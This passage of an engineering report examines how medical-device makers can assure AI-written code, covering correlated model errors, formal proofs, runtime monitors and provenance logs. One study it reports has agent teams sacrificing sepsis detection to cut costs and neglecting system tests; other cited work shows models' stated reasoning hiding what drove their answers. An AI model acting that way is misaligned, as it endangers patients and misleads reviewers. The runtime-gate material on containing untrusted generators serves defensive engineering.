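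*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit across 224 short programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. Using a different model helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

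Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on test questions and reports that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with models from the same developer and with more accurate models. A smaller exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that four GPT and Claude models all failed 6 of 46 difficult science questions. Both studies tested older models on questions with fixed answers, but Nogueira and colleagues saw the same tendency in code.

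A manufacturer that uses one model to write the alarm and another to test it should therefore choose models from different developers, and still expect them to share some mistakes. A person who knows how nurses use the pump is a more independent source of expected results, though the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment also misunderstood some of the same things. Clearer requirements make shared misreadings less likely. For example, "two minutes after the nurse presses mute" is harder to misread than "after two minutes".

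### Teams of agents that check less

Companies can also divide a program among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible.

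Teams of agents usually gave up more safety to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's safety record when it works alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave.

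Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Many agents treated the problem as outside their part of the job. These differences explained about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but less of it in the recommender task.

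Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change any file.

The study covers only Claude models, most of them since superseded, and a medical device maker should not let agents choose between safety and cost in the first place. But any project that divides up the work can neglect to run the assembled program, as happened in the study. If eight agents each write part of the infusion pump's software, the manufacturer should make a named person responsible for integration and system tests and not assume that one of the agents will run them.

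### FORGE: sending failed proofs back to the agent

Tests cover only selected inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input. For the function with two 32-bit inputs mentioned at the start, a proof could show, without running the code, that the result always stays between 0 and 50. Few companies use this method widely, partly because it requires specialised mathematical skills.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE that lets a coding agent write ordinary Java and hides the mathematics from the developer. It works in seven steps:

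1. Engineers write a numbered list of requirements.
2. The agent writes the Java in five rounds, starting with the overall structure and ending with a review of its own work. Simple checks confirm that the program compiles, that every requirement has some code linked to it, and that the code follows a restricted style.
3. A conventional program turns the Java into a structured model of the code.
4. Another program converts this into a state machine, which lists the controller's modes and the events that move it from one to another.
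5. Templates translate the models into three formal languages.
6. Three verification tools look for different faults. Dafny checks that each change of mode keeps its stated promises, FDR4 checks that the controller cannot get stuck or loop forever without responding, and Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts always remain true. An audit rejects any proof that passed only because it had nothing to prove.
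7. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction that points to the relevant Java code, and the agent tries again from step 2.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on a small ground robot (23 requirements), a safety controller for an underwater vehicle (51) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (81). They ran each case five times with Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 runs passed every check after two or three attempts, and the automated steps took between about one and 15 minutes per run.

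The three tools differed in what they accepted. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the chemical detector's final mode, which contained no code. Isabelle could not complete its proof because the controller had no defined operation in that mode. FORGE prompted the agent to add an operation that did nothing and stayed in the same mode, and the proof then succeeded.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues ran the agent 30 times with a single attempt and no feedback, and none of the programs passed. The programs were not necessarily all dangerous, because 10 failed partly for using a name that the verification tools reserved for something else, and another 11 did not compile. In a more informative comparison of 15 runs, the agent could correct errors from the compiler and the translation steps but received no results from the verification tools. Every run ended with a program that failed at least one tool, so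 ordinary error messages were not enough.

FORGE has limits that matter to a safety assessor. Its proofs apply to models it extracted from the Java code, and nobody has yet proved that the extraction preserves the program's meaning. Wei and colleagues have not qualified the toolchain under DO-178C or IEC 61508, and describe its output as evidence for a human engineer to review. FORGE also works only on event-driven controllers written in a restricted form of Java, whereas most pumps would use C or C++.

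The largest gap is between the requirements and the proofs. FORGE checks that each requirement has some code linked to it, but not that the code meets the requirement. It derives the Dafny specification from the Java, so a wrong number in the program may appear in the specification too. If the underwater vehicle had to avoid obstacles within 10 metres and the agent wrote 5, the proofs could still succeed.

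### What a proof needs from people

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 150 lines an hour, one person would need about 113,000 hours to read it, or 57 years of full-time work.

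Nobody has to read the whole proof to know that it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checker applies the same rules to every step whether a person or a model wrote it. Certifying the proof did not require knowing how Claude found the argument, how many attempts failed, or whether Claude could explain it.

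Formal proof is the strongest case against treating unknown provenance as a permanent defect. If a manufacturer could state exactly what the dose code must do and prove that the code does it, the proof would supply much of the confidence that development records normally provide. An agent could write the proof, since a proof checker would reject it if any step was wrong.

However, the checker establishes only that the proof supports the statement. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians already agree on its meaning. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof of it must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis, but this takes far less work than reading the proof.

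A pump has no such settled statement. A manufacturer could prove that its pump never delivers more than 50 millilitres an hour, but a pump that never starts would also meet that requirement. The manufacturer could add that the pump must deliver the prescribed dose to within 5%, but the proof would still not cover a nurse loading a stronger concentration than the software expects. The proof would also depend on the flow sensor being accurate and on the compiler and processor working as their makers describe.

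Formal proof therefore moves some of the reviewer's work from the code to the specification. This may be worthwhile for the 2,000 lines that calculate doses and sound alarms, because pharmacists, nurses and engineers can question a specification of a few pages more easily than the program. They would need to ask what happens when the container runs empty, when two alarms occur together, and when the hospital changes the concentration of the drug. The manufacturer would still have to test the finished pump with real sensors and real users, since a proof cannot show that the specification describes the hospital correctly.

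## Can the rest of the system guard against faults in the code?

A manufacturer can design a device so that faults missed by pre-release checks do little harm. Engineers used this approach for untrusted software long before language models could write code. Bishop and colleagues listed ways to isolate software of uncertain pedigree, restrict which of its features the system uses, check its results, block dangerous actions with external interlocks, and detect when it locks up. They offered these defences as an alternative to evidence that the software rarely fails. None of the defences requires knowing how the code was developed, so they also suit AI-generated code.

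### Keeping a fault from spreading

For Class C software, clause 5.3.5 of IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to identify any "segregation" (keeping parts of a program apart) needed to control risk, and to state how it will ensure that it works. Suppose the agent also wrote the infusion pump's display code. If that code writes past the end of a list in memory, it could overwrite the alarm's flow limit, and the alarm would fail even though its own code is correct.

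The Johner Institute considers software with its own processor and memory to be sufficiently segregated in most cases. It finds segregation harder to justify when components share a processor, because a crash of the whole program stops all of them. StarFish Medical's *Class C Firmware for Medical Devices* suggests running control logic and alarm logic on separate microcontrollers (small computers on single chips) where necessary. It also gives each piece of shared data a single owner, the only component that may change the data, though any component may read it.

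These arrangements can weaken as the code changes. The Johner Institute warns that developers often add an unplanned function that links two components and undermines the segregation described in the design documents. An agent asked to make the display respond faster might do the same. The manufacturer can guard against this with an automatic check that rejects any connection not in the approved architecture.

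In the car industry, "freedom from interference" means that erroneous behaviour in one software element cannot make another fail (Favaro, 2013). Interference can involve time, memory or communication. For example, a component might use so much processor time that another misses its deadline, overwrite another's data, or flood it with messages. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* (2012) points out that components of the same integrity level can also interfere with each other, and that no single form of isolation is enough. According to the chip maker Analog Devices, ISO 26262 requires a dependent failure analysis, which examines whether a fault in one part could cause failures in another.

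Aircraft makers once got much of this protection by giving the autopilot, the displays and other functions separate computers. Sharing one computer saves weight, space and power but gives faults new ways to spread. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, proposed as a "gold standard" that the shared design should keep faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and dedicated communication lines.

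Partitioning is meant to meet this standard in two ways. Spatial partitioning stops one function from changing another function's code or private data, or commanding that function's equipment. A hardware unit checks each memory access against a table of permitted addresses, and a small, trusted part of the operating system controls the table. Temporal partitioning protects each function's access to the processor and other shared resources, for example by giving each function a guaranteed slice of time.

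Rushby cites the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, in which keyboard data overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Spatial partitioning should block that kind of fault, but engineers must still show that their partitions work. Rapita Systems quotes a warning in ARINC 653, the standard for the interface between aircraft operating systems and applications, that complying with the standard does not assure robust partitioning.

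Partitioning also doesn't stop wrong values from passing through the channels that functions are supposed to use. If the agent's dose routine sends the motor controller a rate of 28.9 millilitres an hour when the patient needs 13.1, partitioning won't catch the error, because every memory access is legal and every message arrives on time. The FAA's comparison of DO-178C with its predecessor highlights a new check for this problem. Where critical software receives data from less critical software, reviewers should confirm that the critical software can guard against erroneous inputs.

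Separate processors and memory did not protect one model of insulin pump from a fault in its phone app. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) describes how the app kept crashing and restarting. Each restart caused more Bluetooth traffic over a permitted connection, which could drain the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024 the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

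### Innolitics's wrapper

A wrapper is software that surrounds an untrusted component and controls what goes in and out. Innolitics proposes one for AI-generated prototypes such as the cardiologists' heart-failure program described earlier. The method has five steps:

1. Establish the boundary. Engineers work with the cardiologists to specify the algorithm's input format, its output, and its required speed and accuracy.
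2. Analyse the risks. They ask what would happen if the data were corrupt, the algorithm raised a false alarm or a cardiologist misread the result. They then choose protections, some of them outside the algorithm, such as a signal-quality check in the wearable monitor.
3. Build the wrapper. It rejects bad data before the algorithm sees it, catches crashes, and checks that each result is within expected bounds.
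4. Clean up the code. Engineers deal with the third-party packages as described earlier, and remove duplicate interfaces that the language model wrote.
5. Verify the result. Automated tests exercise the wrapper and the algorithm together, including edge cases and failures. A table links each requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

Innolitics calls the result "a fully compliant medical device", but the case study is hypothetical and no regulator has reviewed the device. Innolitics also sells this kind of work, including a service that guarantees regulatory clearance. The steps in the case study are sensible engineering, but it does not show how many of the algorithm's errors the wrapper would catch.

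There is some experimental evidence that wrappers can work. Randell (2004) reported a case study in which engineers added a protective wrapper to a steam boiler system. Preliminary results indicated that it was very effective in reducing serious failures. Boilers suit this method because engineers know the safe ranges for pressure and water level. But an algorithm can wrongly report that a heart is healthy while staying within every bound the wrapper checks.

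### Checking the pump's dose

The infusion pump shows what different checks can catch. For a drug that doctors prescribe by body weight, the pump calculates

rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 / concentration (µg/mL)

The 60 converts minutes to hours. For a dose of 5, a weight of 70 kg and a concentration of 1,600, the rate is 5 × 70 × 60 / 1,600, or 13.1 mL/h.

Suppose the hospital's record gives the patient's weight as 154 lb, which is about 70 kg, but the agent's code ignores the unit and uses 154 kg. The rate becomes 28.9 mL/h. The patient receives 28.9 × 1,600 / (60 × 70), or 11 µg/kg/min, more than twice the prescribed dose.

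The manufacturer might add a wrapper that rejects any dose above 20 µg/kg/min. This would stop a thousandfold error, such as reading 5 micrograms as 5 milligrams, because the wrapper would calculate a dose of 5,000. It would not stop the weight error. If the wrapper uses the same wrong weight to convert the rate back into a dose, it calculates 5, which is the dose the doctor ordered. Even with the correct weight, it calculates 11, which is below the limit.

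An independent recalculation can catch this fault. A second routine reads the original record, converts 154 lb to 69.9 kg and obtains 13.1 mL/h. The two results differ by far more than rounding error, so the pump does not start and displays a prompt for the nurse to check the order. The second routine must also handle bad data without crashing. The Johner Institute gives a similar example in which one component checks the radiation dose calculated by another. It considers the two sufficiently segregated if the first component miscalculates the dose, but not if the first can send a value that crashes the second.

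If the mistake happens earlier, when someone types 154 into a field labelled "kg", both routines receive the same wrong weight and calculate 28.9 mL/h, so comparing their results does not reveal it. The same limitation applied to Charles Babbage's 1837 suggestion, quoted in Electronic Design, to calculate a complicated formula in two ways and compare the results. He assumed that both calculations would use the same constants, so a wrong constant would affect both.

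The pump needs information from another source to catch a wrong input. It could compare the record with a reading from a scale in the patient's bed, or display "154 kg (340 lb)" for the nurse to confirm. The scale is the more independent check, because a busy nurse may confirm the number without looking at the patient.

### Forcing a safe state

A monitor can also take control away from faulty software. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller normally runs the equipment. If the equipment approaches the edge of its safe range, a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simpler controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, not do everything the complex one does.

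Recent work applies Simplex mainly to AI that runs inside the equipment, but it can also supervise ordinary code that an agent wrote. In the pump, a separate processor could measure the flow and cut power to the motor if the flow exceeds a fixed limit. This would protect a patient on a strong painkiller from a large overdose, whatever the cause. The pump can stop in this case because a nurse can respond to the alarm and treat the pain another way.

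Stopping is less safe when a patient depends on the drug. The insulin pump recall involved injuries from devices that had stopped. For such drugs, the fallback might be to continue for a limited time at the last rate a nurse confirmed, while the alarm alerts staff. The manufacturer has to choose the fallback for each drug, because no single action is safe for every patient.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out when a safety guarantee can hold regardless of what software proposed an action. They call that software the generator, and the check that accepts or rejects its proposals the gate.

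Testing each proposal separately is not enough if the generator can keep submitting proposals. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If ten proposals are all unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, the chance is about 92%.

Wan and colleagues' solution is for the gate to work out the whole set of acceptable actions from its own information, without using anything new that the generator supplies. The generator must also have no other way to control the equipment. If it proposes an action outside the set, the fallback takes over. The probability of breaking the safety rule during a run is then at most

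*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₜ + *η*

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the gate's set contains an unsafe action at each step, and *η* is the remaining risk in the design of the gate and fallback. If the pump's gate makes one decision a second, with a risk of one in a billion each time, these risks add up to about one in 11,600 per day, plus *η*.

The bound stays the same if the manufacturer replaces the generator, even with a hostile one. This is a strong argument for accepting dose code of unknown origin in the pump, at least for the hazards the gate covers. The manufacturer would instead need good evidence for the gate, the fallback and the sensors. It would also have to show that the agent's code cannot reach the motor by another route, which requires segregation.

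Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on what any gate can do when it cannot see the true situation. Consider a patient who really weighs 154 kg and another who weighs 70 kg but has the same wrong record. The first needs 28.9 mL/h, which is an overdose for the second. For two situations that require different safe decisions,

*a* + *b* + *δ* ≥ 1

where *a* is the risk of allowing an unsafe action, *b* is the permitted chance of failing to allow a necessary one, and *δ* measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the gate sees only the record, *δ* is 0. A gate that allows the heavier patient's dose 99% of the time must then allow the lighter patient's overdose at least 99% of the time. Better code cannot change this, but a bed scale can raise *δ*.

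Containment therefore works best when the equipment has a safe state and the monitor has enough information to detect danger. A gas valve that can close when the pressure sensor shows a high reading meets both conditions. The pump meets them when its motor runs out of control, but not always when a plausible dose has been calculated from the wrong patient weight.

### When a wrong answer looks normal

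Errors in diagnostic software often produce no obvious sign of danger for a monitor to detect. QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British family doctors used a version built into TPP's SystmOne record system. The MHRA (2016) reported that this version had given some patients scores that were too high or too low. A range check would not have detected a score of 8% that should have been 14%, since both are ordinary results.

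The fault was in code mapping, the step that links codes in the medical record to the calculator's inputs. According to an incident briefing on the website of the doctors' magazine Pulse, TPP identified the errors in April 2016, but scores may have been inaccurate since 2009. Up to 270,000 patients may have been affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), although the MHRA considered the overall risk to patients low.

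Scores were correct if doctors cleared the automatically filled fields and entered the information by hand, and the online calculator was also unaffected. A second calculator that received the same mapped data would have produced the same wrong score. Separately entering data for a sample of patients into the online calculator and comparing the scores could have exposed the fault. Monitoring the average score might not have worked, because high and low errors can cancel out.

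Once TPP knew about the problem, it could temporarily disable the calculator while doctors used other methods. The software therefore had a reasonably safe state, but nothing triggered it for years. Innolitics's hypothetical heart-failure detector would have the same problem. If it missed the disease in a patient with an unusual heartbeat, the wrapper would need a second source of diagnostic information to detect the error.

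### When the same agent writes the monitor

Run-time verification checks a program's behaviour against precise rules while it runs. One rule for the pump might be that the motor must stop within two seconds whenever the flow exceeds its limit. Engineers can write the rule in a formal language and use a conventional tool to turn it into a monitor.

In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests that language models could help translate plain-English requirements into such rules, but warns that the results "cannot be accepted at face value". Ferrando would still use formal methods to construct and enforce the monitor. This would ensure that the monitor follows its rules, but engineers must still check that the rules are right. If an agent writes "twenty seconds" instead of "two", even a correctly built monitor will respond too late.

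Using the same agent to write the dose code and the monitor adds the risk that both will contain the same wrong assumption. If both treat every weight as kilograms, both will calculate 28.9 mL/h from a recorded weight of 154 lb. Running them on separate processors will not help, because the mistake is in both programs. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that using a different model would not remove this risk.

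*GURU* describes a similar concern in nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program share the same faults and engineers use different designs as a defence. The pump's monitor could use a different physical measurement, such as the weight of the drug container. This would reveal a motor that delivers more drug than the dose code requested, but detecting a mistake in the request itself would still require the recalculation from the original record.

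The manufacturer's best option is to keep the monitor small and have people write its requirements from the risk analysis rather than from the agent's code. At the review speed of 150 lines an hour used earlier, an engineer could read a 200-line monitor in about 80 minutes. Engineers should then introduce faults to confirm that the monitor responds. They could send it the record of 154 lb, make the dose code request an excessive rate, and overload the connection between the two processors. The Johner Institute says manufacturers regularly omit this kind of evidence for segregation, partly because crashes and memory overflows can be hard to simulate.

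## Can the origin and history of AI-generated code be recorded?

AI-generated code does not have to be of unknown provenance. The software that runs a coding agent passes every prompt, file and command between the model and the project, so it can save them all. Nobody could keep such a full record of a human programmer, who weighs ideas silently and deletes drafts. The infusion pump's manufacturer has no history of the dose and alarm code because it did not keep the agent's log, but it can keep one for the next change. Good records would also help the manufacturer show that the code is not software of unknown provenance (SOUP).

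### What a useful record holds

*Insecure by design?*, a 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues on the security of AI-assisted programming, advises organisations to choose coding assistants that can log prompts and responses, store data for audits and trace the origin of generated code. If an assistant lacks these features, a company can route the assistant's traffic through an internal gateway that records each exchange. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, lists the contents of an agent's session in more detail: the prompts, the tools the agent used, the results, the model's reasoning, and the files or outside systems the agent changed.

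A safety assessor would also ask which requirement led to the change and who approved it. The table shows a record for a change that makes the pump's muted alarm sound again after two minutes. The names and figures are fictional. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so recalculating it and comparing the results shows whether anyone has altered the file.

| Subject | Entry | Where the manufacturer keeps it |
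|---|---|---|
| Requirement | ALM-014, version 3: a muted alarm sounds again 120 seconds after the nurse presses mute | Requirements database |
| Prompts | A request to implement ALM-014 in the alarm task, plus version 12 of the company's standing instructions | Session log |
| Context files | Alarm source file, timer definitions and coding rules, each with its hash | Session log |
| Model and agent | ExampleModel 4.2, fixed version of 3 November 2026; ExampleAgent 2.8 | Session log and a label on the change |
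| Settings | Temperature 0, no internet access, no permission to install packages | Session log |
| Tool calls | 31 in total: 12 file reads, 6 edits, 5 compilations and 8 test runs | Session log |
| Intermediate changes | First version counted from when the alarm first sounded; the agent corrected it after a test failed | Session log |
| Accepted change | Lines 212 to 238 of the alarm file; no new packages | Version control |
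| Test results | A second engineer wrote 14 tests from the requirement; 13 passed on the first version and all 14 on the last | Test system |
| Build | Firmware 3.6.0, with its hash and the source revision | Signed build attestation |
| Approval | A. Meyer compared the change with ALM-014 and approved it on 18 November 2026 | Review system |

An ordinary version history would omit the agent's first attempt. From a record of that attempt, a later engineer can learn that the requirement is easy to misread and that a test caught the mistake, so the same test may be worth adding for the pump's other timers.

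The manufacturer must also protect the log, because people put sensitive information into prompts. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) cites a study of network traffic at 12 companies, in which 8.5% of prompts to public models contained private data such as customer emails, access keys or unreleased code. If a company stores full prompts in version control, a password pasted by mistake can be hard to erase.

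### Labels, build attestations and bills of materials

The simplest record is a label in the version-control commit message. In early 2026 the Linux kernel project began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line if an AI tool had helped them. The original format gave the agent's name and the model's version, and Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed to simplify it. Such a label is easy to search for, but it omits the prompts and test results, and contributors have to remember to add it.

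Software can record the origin of AI-generated code automatically. The open-source tool agentdiff connects to common coding agents and saves the agent's name, the model, part of the prompt and the line numbers with each change. It also digitally signs the record.

A signed build attestation covers the next stage, in which a build service turns source code into the finished program. The service records which source revision it used, how it built the program and the hash of the resulting file, then signs the record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open-source security framework, defines levels of assurance for these records. If someone replaced the pump's firmware on its way to the factory, the hash of the new file would not match the one in the attestation.

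A build attestation starts from the source code, so it does not show how a person or an agent wrote that code. SLSA's newer source track covers part of this gap by addressing how changes enter the version history. Its highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is less suitable for recording an agent's work. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models and their training data, but these fields describe models that are part of a product, and the pump does not contain one. CycloneDX can also describe how a component was produced, so the manufacturer could name its coding agent there. The manufacturer would still need a separate log for the hundreds of changes that went into that component.

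### Open formats for agent sessions

Companies that use several coding agents may want all of them to produce the same kind of record. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the coding-tool company Cursor, defines a common format. Each record must include an identifier, a time and the files involved. It can also include the tool, the model, the source revision and a link to the conversation that produced each range of lines. The format classifies the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown.

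For the change to the pump's alarm, the record would list lines 212 to 238 as contributed by an AI and link to the session. An engineer who later questioned line 220 would use the version-control system to find the revision that last changed it, then open the trace for that revision and find the range that includes the line. The format has no dedicated fields for the requirement, the test results or the person who approved the change, but a company can add them as custom data.

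Cursor published version 0.1.0 of the Agent Trace format as a request for comments. This version leaves companies to decide where to store the records and how to keep them accurate when they merge two branches of code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the maker of the Devin coding agent, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. In April 2026 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks rated the format "Assess" in its own entry, *Agent Trace* (2026), and reported early interest from teams.

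*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed a format for recording the agent session itself, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. According to slides for an IETF meeting, no IETF standard existed for such records across vendors. The proposal was an early draft due to expire on 29 August 2026, so a manufacturer could not treat it as a settled standard.

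The slides also promised cryptographic proof that the recorded behaviour matches the actual behaviour, but a digital signature shows only who signed the log and that nobody has changed it since. If the logging software missed a command that the agent ran, the signature on the incomplete log would still be valid.

### What a log cannot show

A development log can be complete even if the design is unsafe. ALM-014 does not specify what should happen if a nurse presses mute again before the two minutes are up. If the agent's code restarts the timer each time, a nurse who presses mute every 90 seconds could keep the alarm silent indefinitely while the drug line is blocked. The log would still list an approved requirement, 14 successful tests and a named reviewer. Someone who knows how nurses use the pump would have to notice that the requirement is incomplete.

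Engineers can check the log by applying the six recorded edits, in order, to the source code from before the session. If the result differs from the code that the reviewer accepted, someone made a change outside the session or the log is incomplete. Rerunning the prompt can't confirm the log, since the model may write different code.

A log may also contain the model's explanations of its choices, written either while it works on a problem or afterwards in a design note. These explanations may not reflect what produced the code. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models' written reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

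A model's later explanation of how it produced an answer can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Newer models have replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a manufacturer would need evidence that its own agent's explanations were more reliable before treating them as a design record.

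An agent's design note can still help if engineers treat it as a set of claims to check. For example, they can read the code to check whether the timer starts when the nurse presses mute. The code does not show whether the agent chose to read the sensor every 10 milliseconds to save battery power, so an engineer should decide whether that interval is suitable and record their own reason instead of the agent's.

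### Copied code and its licences

A session log does not show which training data influenced a passage of code. During training, each example slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, and the finished model has no index that links its output to particular examples. Cursor explicitly leaves training data out of Agent Trace.

A manufacturer can still search for copied code with snippet matching, which compares the source code itself with a large collection of open-source projects. Most scanning tools miss copied code because they read only the package list. OpenChain considers snippet matching a basic check for embedded software, because C and C++ projects often include copied source files without any package list. A match shows that the same text exists elsewhere, but does not prove that the model copied it or identify which of several projects it came from.

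Copied code can bring legal duties. Selling a pump distributes the software inside it, and distribution triggers the duty to disclose source code under licences such as the GNU General Public License. A few lines of purely functional code may have no copyright protection, but longer passages often do. In June 2026 an appeal over one of the dismissed claims against GitHub Copilot was still pending. OpenChain knew of no reported case in which anyone had sued a company merely for using AI-generated code.

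Copilot can also block suggestions that match about 150 or more characters of public code, which is only a few lines of C. GitHub has said that copying of this length happens about 1% of the time, but independent studies report higher rates.

Neither the filter nor a licence scan shows whether copied code is safe. Other tools compare a program with code samples that contain known security flaws. They can find copied flaws that do not appear in the package list and ordinary static analysis misses.

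### Packages that do not exist

A model may also recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns that models often suggest a particular name can publish a harmful package under it. An agent that tries to install the package then installs the attacker's version instead of getting an error.

Glas and colleagues include invented packages among the risks of AI coding assistants, but their paper uses no data of its own and cites earlier work by Bar Lanyado, one of its authors. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent packages, using 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Those models are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

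For the pump's manufacturer, this is a bigger risk in the web server that sends drug limits to the pumps than in the pump's own C code, which is less likely to use packages from a public registry. Glas and colleagues recommend checking whether a suggested package exists, who wrote it, whether anyone maintains it, and whether it is secure. Restricting agents to modules that people have already approved, as described earlier, would also keep invented packages out.

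### Should every AI-written line carry a label?

Belozerov and colleagues want companies to mark every AI-written line. The tag would record the model, the prompt and the time, either in the commit message or at the top of the file. An automated system could then send the marked code for extra analysis or a licence check. They cite a six-month pilot in which a simple "AI:" label reduced undetected licence violations by 25%, but the figure comes from a software company's web post. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well such tags work in large projects with thousands of merges a day.

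The Linux kernel project's experience suggests that labels can fail if they depend on contributors' cooperation. In July 2026 Corbet circulated a patch in which Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, argued that naming the model added "little or no useful information" and gave AI companies free advertising. The project shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to abolish the label, objecting that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had a clear reason for collecting the information (quoted in Pinchart, 2026, *Re*, a reply on the project's mailing list).

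The Linux kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the AI-labelling requirement in October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the label. One developer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. If 90% of the changes had also involved AI, and every label was accurate, then about 89% of the unlabelled changes would have involved AI, so a reviewer could infer almost nothing from a missing label.

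According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Laurent Pinchart argued that the project should set clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that contributors must understand their code, whatever tools they use. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that without labels nobody can readily tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer calls for the label, but it still states that only a human can sign off a change and that this person takes full responsibility for it. Maintainers also want contributors to explain how they made a change in the cover letter that introduces it.

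It can also be unclear what counts as AI assistance. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the Linux kernel project reviews each patch with several models. If a programmer writes a function by hand and then corrects it on a model's advice, readers might disagree about whether the result is human code or AI-assisted code.

Labels on individual lines become less informative as people and agents edit the same code. Suppose an agent writes a 40-line alarm function, an engineer changes the time limit on one line, and a second agent reformats the whole function. Version control will record the second agent's session as the last to change all 40 lines, although the engineer chose the most important number. Agent Trace could mark the function as "mixed", but that would not show who decided what. It can store a hash to help find lines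 that have moved, but the hash no longer matches after any edit to those lines.

Recording each change avoids much of this problem, because later edits add to the history without replacing it. A manufacturer can also keep complete records more easily than the kernel project, which relies on outside contributors to report what they did. It can require its staff to use approved agents and have the gateway save each session automatically. The manufacturer should still check unlabelled code carefully, because otherwise a missing label would let dangerous code through.

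The manufacturer also has a good reason to record the model's version, although the kernel developers found little use for it. If the manufacturer discovers that ExampleModel 4.2 often starts timers from the wrong event, it can find every change made with that version, including code that engineers have since edited, and retest the affected timers.

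## What have developers and manufacturers found in practice?

Most teams that write embedded software already use AI coding tools, including many whose employers forbid it. Developers who have described the results mostly report faster work on small, routine tasks and more to review afterwards. Few measured either effect, and almost all work for companies that sell related products or services.

### Use with and without permission

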